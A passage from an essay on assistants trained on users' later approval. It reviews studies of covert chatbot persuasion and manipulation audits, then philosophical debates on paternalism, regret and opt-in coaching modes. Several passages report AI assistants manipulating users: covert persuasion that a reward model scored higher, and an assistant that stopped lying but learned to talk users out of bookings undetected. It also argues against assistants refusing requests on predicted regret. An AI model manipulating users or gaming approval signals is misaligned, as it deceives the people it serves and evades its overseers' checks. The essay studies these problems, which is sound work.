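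These were open arguments that participants had agreed to join. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied covert persuasion in everyday use. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for a month before the experiment. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

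| Kind of persuasion | Shift on a three-question scale | Shift in support for $1,500 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks, covert | 0.034 SD | 1 percentage point |
| One conversation, open | 0.36 SD | 21 percentage points |

The 1-point shift could easily be due to chance, and the 0.034 SD effect was only just statistically significant. The effect was small partly because the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was meant to persuade never encountered the subject. But even among those who did, the estimated effect was only 0.068 SD, probably because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument.

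This is reassuring about hidden political campaigns, but less so about an assistant rewarded for users' later approval. Such an assistant would benefit from influencing how Dana sees her own quarrel, and she brings that up herself, so it would not need to change the subject. Velez and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which participants had to discuss social media with the chatbot. A version that presented social media favourably improved people's opinion of it by 0.17 SD more than a balanced version did, and the difference was still 0.10 SD three weeks later. By comparison, six weeks without Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.06 SD. The two scales measure different things, but a platform whose assistant praised it could plausibly raise its ratings more by changing users' opinions than by improving their lives.

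Users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to find it biased (0.12 SD) and less inclined to keep using it (0.11 SD). Training on approval or retention would therefore discourage clumsy manipulation, but it might only make the remaining manipulation subtler. When Velez and colleagues had the chatbot answer the same messages under the covert and the openly persuasive instructions, a public reward model scored the covert replies 0.41 SD higher.

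### What each defence blocks

| Defence | Works best against | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recording goals beforehand | Changed values, lowered expectations | Hidden alternatives, flattering explanations |
| Asking at several times | Explanations and other influence that wears off | Lasting changes in values, alternatives nobody discovers |
| Comparing with people who never used the system | Lowered expectations, changed values | Hidden alternatives, harm to a small minority |
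| Having outsiders read conversations | False explanations, omission of obvious alternatives | Subtle discouragement, slow changes in values |
| Checking outcomes | Flattering explanations, lowered expectations | Changed values, hidden alternatives that nobody checks |
| Using the measure only for evaluation | The direct reward for all four | Manipulation learned from other signals |

Before she talks to the assistant, Dana could write down what she wants on a form it can't see. If she writes that she wants her partner to understand why she was hurt, the assistant gains less by later convincing her that she only needed to vent. It could still tell her, wrongly, that he does understand. Holding people to their first goals can also do harm. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy user, Charlie, who at first endorses his own unhealthy ways of thinking. A chatbot that served his initial preferences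 would encourage that thinking, even if he would otherwise have come to question it.

Asking at several times helps because persuasion fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If Dana is glad of the message after a week but not after six months, the assistant's explanation may have stopped persuading her. But she may also have forgotten the details, and if she still uses the assistant, it can persuade her again. Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter rule, which accepts a system only if a person would rate it at least as highly as having no system, whichever state of mind she ended up in. They admit that this rule can be too cautious, and in Bob's case only a system that does nothing passes.

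Researchers can test whether an assistant has changed its users' standards by comparing them with people who have never used it. Suppose users rate the way their quarrels ended at 7 on average, and non-users rate theirs at 6. Both groups also rate the same ten written accounts of other people's quarrels, and users' ratings are 0.8 points higher. Most of the assistant's apparent benefit could then come from making people easier to please. The comparison is fair only if researchers decide at random who gets the assistant. It can also miss harm targeted at a small share of users. If the assistant shifts the standards of 2% of its users by one standard deviation, the average moves by only 0.02 SD, which is too small for most studies to detect. Non-users may also be hard to find once most people use some kind of AI.

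Kanwal and Tran build such a comparison into their limit on influence, which restricts how far users' preferences may drift from what they would have been under a baseline. They suggest that the baseline for an educational system might be a human tutor, since a student who learns nothing is a poor standard. They note that a baseline of no intervention is also inadequate when people are already on a harmful course, such as addiction.

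Outside observers can catch false claims that users miss, and the assistant usually has too little information about these observers to exploit their individual weaknesses. However, Williams and colleagues found that using observers can also train an assistant to manipulate users more subtly. They had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this could stop the assistant from lying about its bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of booking, which the other model often failed to flag as harmful.

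Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could send chatbots the same prompts over time and look for changes in the answers. This would detect a political slant that affects everyone more easily than behaviour that appears only with certain users. Auditors would need to test many kinds of task. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) ranked six leading models by how often they manipulated in each of six settings. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, so a model's rank in negotiations, for example, would be almost no help in predicting its rank elsewhere. Audits would also have to measure whether manipulative tactics work, because a tactic used often may have less effect than one used rarely. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) therefore measured both how often models used such tactics and whether people's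 beliefs and behaviour changed, in experiments on public policy, finance and health.

Checkable outcomes leave less room for interpretation. An airline can confirm that a ticket exists, and the assistant's explanation can't make a broken program run. In hindsight simulation, too, the predicted outcome does not depend on what the assistant told the user. But an assistant scored on the share of its bookings that succeed could improve its score by discouraging difficult trips. To detect this, someone would also have to count the trips people gave up. Most of what Dana cares about in her quarrel has no comparable record to check. If a company scored the assistant on whether the couple were still together after a year, the assistant could learn to persuade people to stay in bad relationships.

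Keeping later approval out of training removes the direct reward for influencing it by any of the four methods. The assistant could still have learned flattery from thumbs-up ratings, and that flattery could still raise its scores in the evaluation. A company can also accidentally restore the reward if it uses the evaluation to choose between versions. Suppose it builds 20 versions that differ equally, and independently, in how much they help people and how much they inflate people's later approval. If it releases the version with the highest approval, that version will on average be about 1.3 standard deviations above the average version in both helping people and inflating their approval.

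## Paternalism and whose judgement should count

Even if a company could stop its assistant from manipulating users and get Dana's honest opinion at any time, it would still have to decide which of her opinions to act on. At eleven at night she wants a harsher draft, but a week later she wishes the assistant had refused to write it. If she had been rested and known how her partner would take the message, she might have wanted something different from both. An assistant that overrides what she wants now for her own good is acting paternalistically, even if she thanks it later.

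### Desires about desires, and ideal advisers

The simplest policy is to do what the user asks now. She usually knows her circumstances better than the assistant does, and she has to live with the result. But the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people also have desires about which of their desires should move them. An unwilling addict craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. When he takes the drug, he can sensibly say that he did it against his will. A "wanton", in Frankfurt's term, also has conflicting desires but does not care which one he acts on. If Dana had said that she did not want to make decisions in anger, an assistant could question her request for a harsher draft without appealing to what she might think later.

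Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so it is unclear why it should have more authority. If its authority depends on a further desire, the series never ends. Frankfurt replied that a person can end the series by identifying wholeheartedly with one desire. But this does not explain how the person came to identify with it, and an assistant that had praised bluntness for months could leave Dana wholeheartedly in favour of her temper.

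Peter Railton looked instead to a better-informed version of the person. In his 1986 account, something is good for a person if she would want it for her actual self if she had full knowledge and reasoned without mistakes. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie does not know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. The advice has to suit the person as he is, so a perfectly calm Dana might tell the real Dana to leave her phone in the kitchen, even though the calm Dana would not need to.

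Philosophers including David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubted in the 1990s that such an adviser could exist. To compare two lives, she would have to know what each is like to live, but someone who has lived in many cultures cannot also know what it is like never to have left one. Sobel added that she might pity the actual person's limited life so much that her advice would be useless. Rosati questioned why anyone should defer to an adviser who had become so different from them.

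An assistant that tries to work out what a user would endorse on reflection is guessing what an ideal adviser would say. Nobody can ask this adviser whether the guess is right, so a company can easily attribute its own opinions to her. A user's later self is easier to consult, because she will exist and can answer questions. Philosophers dispute whether her reasons should count now. Derek Parfit thought that if all reasons come from a person's desires, we cannot explain why her future reasons have authority in the present. Shemmer replies in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* that Parfit was only partly right, because future reasons have this authority only sometimes.

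### Being glad of the worse choice

People often decide what to do by asking whether they will be glad they did it. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes choosing between working on a paper and going to the cinema. She predicts that she will be glad tomorrow if she works, and concludes that she should. The reasoning is good because the benefits of working explain both why she should work and why she will be glad she did.

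A fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a child could reason the same way. She knows that she will love the child and will not wish she had waited. Yet waiting would make it easier for her to get an education and be a good parent. Her later gladness need not involve any mistake, because she could admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited and still reasonably prefer the world that contains her child. But her reason for that preference would be her love for the child, which she does not yet feel when she decides.

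The girl would also be glad if she waited, since she would love the child she had in her twenties. Harman accepts this objection but thinks it does not fully explain the error. People who expect to be glad either way tend to conclude that both options are reasonable, and having a child at fourteen is not. Harman thinks expected gladness is normally good evidence for a choice, but not if it would come from misleading information, from attachment to someone, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

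A reasonable preference can reverse even when the person has learned nothing new. In Parfit's example, a patient can have a very painful operation on Saturday or a less painful one on Sunday. On Thursday, she should choose the Sunday operation. But if she wakes on Sunday unable to remember whether she has had the operation, she will hope that she had the more painful one on Saturday, because then it would be over. An assistant trained on what patients prefer on Sunday morning would learn to book the more painful operation.

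Asking people how glad they are does not help. Harman describes a mother of four who is barely managing and knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If she has the child, she will be intensely glad, because she will love it. If she does not, she will be only mildly glad, because people feel less strongly about having been prudent than about someone they love. Some invented ratings illustrate how this would affect a training signal.

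| Choice | Her rating of it now | Her later rating if she makes it |
|---|---|---|
| No fifth child | 8 | 7 |
| Fifth child | 4 | 9 |

An assistant trained on later ratings would recommend the fifth child. Richard Pettigrew proposed in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that someone facing a choice like this should take a weighted average of her present and future selves' values. If her present self has weight w, having the child is worth 4w + 9(1 − w) and not having the child is worth 8w + 7(1 − w). Having the child has the higher value only if w is less than one third. Pettigrew does not think there is one rational set of weights. A company that trains only on later ratings has set w to zero, probably without considering the choice. The calculation assumes that a 9 from a devoted mother and a 7 from a prudent one are on the same scale.

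This mother at least knows what raising children is like. L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people without children can learn this only by raising them, and that the experience may also change what they value. They therefore cannot decide whether to have children by imagining how it would feel. Parents could tell them how satisfying it has been, and a company with millions of later reports could give a more precise answer. But these reports come from people whom parenthood has already changed, so they have the weakness that Harman identifies.

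Few requests to an assistant lead to choices that greatly change a person's values. If Dana asks which dishwasher to buy, a week after buying it she has the same values and more information, so her later judgement deserves considerable weight. It deserves less if she asked whether to have a child, leave her husband or enter a convent, because those choices may change the values she judges by.

### Deciding on someone else's behalf

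An assistant that acts because it expects the user to be glad is deciding for another person. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, describes an old circus clown who blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. The clown's approval does not make what his father did acceptable. John Rawls gave the similar case of a psychiatrist whose treatment changes a patient's convictions so that she approves of the treatment. The psychiatrist can explain her approval only by pointing to the treatment itself.

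Howard thinks Rawls rejected later approval too quickly. Piano lessons also cause a child to value them, and parents may still be right to insist on them. She proposes predicting the person's attitude under each option. A decision has good support if the person would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably have regretted the alternative. The clown's father fails this test, because a son with healthy legs would have had nothing to regret. The son's gladness might also be an adaptive preference, meaning that he came to like his life because so few others were open to him.

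When people would be glad either way, the test can't settle the choice, which has to be made on other grounds. Harman and Howard discuss hearing parents deciding whether to give their deaf baby a cochlear implant. Harman believes that being deaf is worse than being able to hear and that the parents should choose the implant. Howard rejects that comparison and points out that the child would probably be glad of whichever decision they made.

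Companies usually collect only half of what Howard's test requires, because they ask people only about the advice they got. A trial could supply the rest. If an assistant randomly encouraged half of the users who were thinking of changing careers and discouraged the others, and only the discouraged group had regrets, that would support encouragement. If both groups were glad, their reports would support neither kind of advice. Howard also warns against comparing how glad people would be under each option, because the decision changes the values they judge by. A reward model trained on the strength of later approval makes that comparison.

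### Better off by their own lights

Economists have had a similar argument about public policy. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008) recommends steering people towards better choices without removing any options, for example by enrolling employees in a pension plan they can leave. The aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017), Sunstein finds this test easy to apply in two kinds of case. In the first, people already have a goal and need help reaching it, like a heart patient who wants to take his pills and welcomes text reminders. In the second, people recognise that they have a problem with self-control, like a smoker who has tried to quit.

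The test is less useful when the nudge creates the preference. Sunstein imagines an employee who is enrolled in a cheap health plan and prefers it, but who would have preferred an expensive plan if her employer had enrolled her in that one. She will say she is better off whichever plan the employer picks, so he concedes that somebody has to look directly at her welfare. He still thinks the test rules out some nudges, because if an employee disliked her plan, that would show the employer had chosen badly.

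Sugden (2017), in *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, answers that even this relies too much on later approval. A patient in Sunstein's example agrees to an operation after his doctor stresses its benefits. Sugden points out that if the patient reads a website stressing the risks shortly before surgery, he may wish he had refused. If his judgement depends on how someone presents the facts, the doctor cannot use it to decide how to present them. Dana's reflective endorsement has the same weakness if it changes with the wording of the follow-up question.

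They also disagree about how many people want help. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70% said yes. Sugden objects that the question covered every part of life and any issue, however small. It also began by telling people that many others believed they had such an issue, which is itself a nudge. He would rather count how many people use tools that restrain them. A British betting firm with 2.7 million online users offered a "panic button" that locked a gambler out for a fixed time. It locked about 3,000 accounts a week, which is 0.11% of users, or at most 6% in a year. This probably understates the problem, because some gamblers may not have realised they needed the button. Most participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment kept their phone limits, so demand for help seems to depend heavily on the product and on how a company offers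 it.

Sugden adds that people who support a nudge may want it for others and put up with it themselves. Wide support for less flattering chatbots in a survey could have the same explanation.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid asking which judgement is the true one. Their rule, which ranks one option above another only if people never choose the second when the first is available, has to hold whatever the time of day and whichever option is the default. Suppose Dana would make these choices:

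| Available options | At night | In the morning |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh message or mild message | Harsh | Mild |
| Harsh message or no message | Harsh | None |
| Mild message or no message | Mild | Mild |
| All three | Harsh | Mild |

She never chooses silence when she could send a mild message, so the rule ranks the mild message above silence. It does not rank the harsh message against either of the others. An assistant that urged her to send nothing would therefore go against her own choices, whatever the hour, but the rule does not determine which message the assistant should write.

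Some people would trust Dana's morning choice because she is calmer then, while others would trust her night choice because that is the only time she feels how much the quarrel matters. Bernheim and Rangel argue that her choices alone cannot settle which to trust. Although their rule leaves such conflicts unresolved, it is a good safeguard against paternalism because it never overrules a consistent choice.

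### Withholding an answer because of predicted regret

An assistant that could predict regret might refuse some users' requests. Suppose 1,000 people ask it to write a harsh message, and 100 of them would regret sending it. A model flags 70 of those 100, along with 180 of the other 900. This would be far more accurate than the model built to predict new users' regret from their phone records. Yet if the assistant refused all 250 flagged requests, 72% of the people refused would not have regretted sending the message.

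The company would also stop learning about its mistakes, because users who never got the message they asked for cannot report that they were glad they sent it. Crooked Timber's *Nudge and Democracy* (2011) makes a similar objection to nudging by officials. If ordinary people cannot comment on or correct the experts' decisions, the experts have no systematic way to discover their errors. An assistant could avoid this by explaining its doubts and then writing the message if Dana still wants it. The company would learn from how often people insist and what they think afterwards.

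Predicted regret can be a poor reason for an assistant to refuse a request, even when the prediction is right. A patient may ask how long people with her diagnosis usually live and wish the next day that she had not found out, yet still endorse having been free to ask. An assistant that withheld the figure would spare her the regret by taking away a decision she thinks was hers.

Refusing for the sake of other people needs a different justification. If Dana's draft threatens her partner, the assistant can decline because of the harm to him, even if she would never regret it.

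### Average users and unusual ones

Predictions of regret usually rely on what happened to other people. Suppose most people who enter a religious order leave within a few years and wish they had never joined. An assistant trained on their reports would discourage everyone, including the few who would have been happy there for life.

Ordinary reward models can favour the majority's preference even when a minority has much more at stake. If 90% of users prefer a gentle reply to a blunt one, a model that doesn't distinguish between users will score the gentle reply higher by ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2, and the assistant will be gentle with everyone. Suppose gentleness benefits each person in the majority by 1 and harms each person in the minority by 20, perhaps because they miss a warning unless it is blunt. The average effect is then 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, but the score difference is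 still 2.2 because comparisons record which reply people chose and not how much it mattered to them.

Anderson and colleagues want developers to check whether some groups get more agreement, disagreement or refusals than others. This would find problems in the groups that the developer thought to compare. Adapting to each person would help more, but the assistant would need to know more about them, which would make them easier to manipulate and leave the company with more of their private information.

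### What follow-up costs in privacy

A follow-up about an angry message also involves Dana's partner, who never agreed to it. If he sees a notification asking whether she regrets the message, it could start another quarrel. The opt-in and minimal data collection that Anderson and colleagues recommend would reduce these risks. However, they also want a wellbeing mode to watch for patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance, growing distress and disrupted sleep. An assistant can notice these only if it remembers a good deal about someone's private life, so they have to compromise between collecting little data and detecting these patterns.

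Survey researchers can protect individual answers with a method called randomised response. When Dana is asked whether she has regrets, her phone secretly flips a coin. On heads it sends her true answer, and on tails it sends "yes" or "no" at random. Nobody who sees a "yes" can be sure that she regrets anything. If 10% of users have regrets, about 30% of the answers will be "yes" (0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50%), and the company can calculate the true rate from that figure.

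This protection makes small differences harder to detect. A fall in regret from 10% to 9% would appear as a fall from 30% to 29.5%. The company would need about 131,000 answers per version, instead of 13,500, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Randomised response also hides only the answer, so the company would still have to keep the conversation to train on that answer.

### A mode that people choose

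Anderson and colleagues try to limit paternalism by leaving the ordinary assistant in place and letting people opt in to another mode. Users would choose among three roles: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, and a coach that challenges them. When the assistant pushes back, it should briefly give a reason based on the user's stated goals or on evidence. The user could then overrule it, change the goal or switch roles. If Dana had chosen the coach and told it she wanted to stop sending messages in anger, it could remind her of this at the third draft. If she replied that tonight was different, it would write the draft.

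This arrangement gives weight both to what Dana wanted when she was calm and to what she wants now. It also answers the complaint that people cannot correct the experts, provided that users can overrule the coach quickly and the company studies how often they do. If the coach argued through five more replies before giving in, she would have an override in name only. Too much pressure can also backfire, because people tend to resist when they feel someone is restricting their freedom.

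An opt-in mode will probably do least for people who do not think they need it. It can also make someone worse off even though she chose it freely. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2008) describes a man who shares a prize equally to avoid feeling guilty. He might be happier if someone else gave him all of it, but nobody could learn this from his choices, because he would feel just as guilty if he chose to let someone else decide. Suppose the concierge is worth 8 to Dana and the coach is worth 5, but refusing an available coach makes her feel lazy, which reduces the concierge's value to her from 8 to 1. She will choose the coach and get 5. If the company had never offered a coach, she would have had 8. The company could not detect this from her choice, because she would also choose the coach if it were simply better for her.

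Anderson and colleagues admit that opting in does not remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and interface design can still steer people. For example, a button marked "coach" attracts different users from one marked "strict mode". They want auditors to examine these choices and providers to disclose what each mode is trained for. Kanwal and Tran go further, arguing that no design is neutral because even asking people what they prefer can change their preferences.

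Defenders of the ordinary assistant fear that a model trained for wellbeing would be intrusive and moralising. Anderson and colleagues answer that their mode would be opt-in and would not replace the ordinary assistant. Other critics object that long-run outcomes are too noisy and too private to train on. Anderson and colleagues reply that training on engagement and retention can also have long-term effects on people's lives, and that nobody audits them. If so, keeping the present signals would not leave users alone either. A feed that keeps Dana up until one in the morning is steering her, although it is not paternalistic, because nobody designed it for her own good. But the fact that companies already steer people does not justify any particular way of steering them, and a company that claims to know what is good for its users may find it harder to notice when it is wrong.

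A company could measure the influence of its defaults by starting a random half of consenting new users in the coach mode and the rest in the concierge mode, and telling everyone how to switch. If 80% of each group were still in their original mode after a month, that would mean at least 60% of users stay in whichever mode the company gives them. The company could not then cite the number of people using the coach as evidence that they had chosen it.
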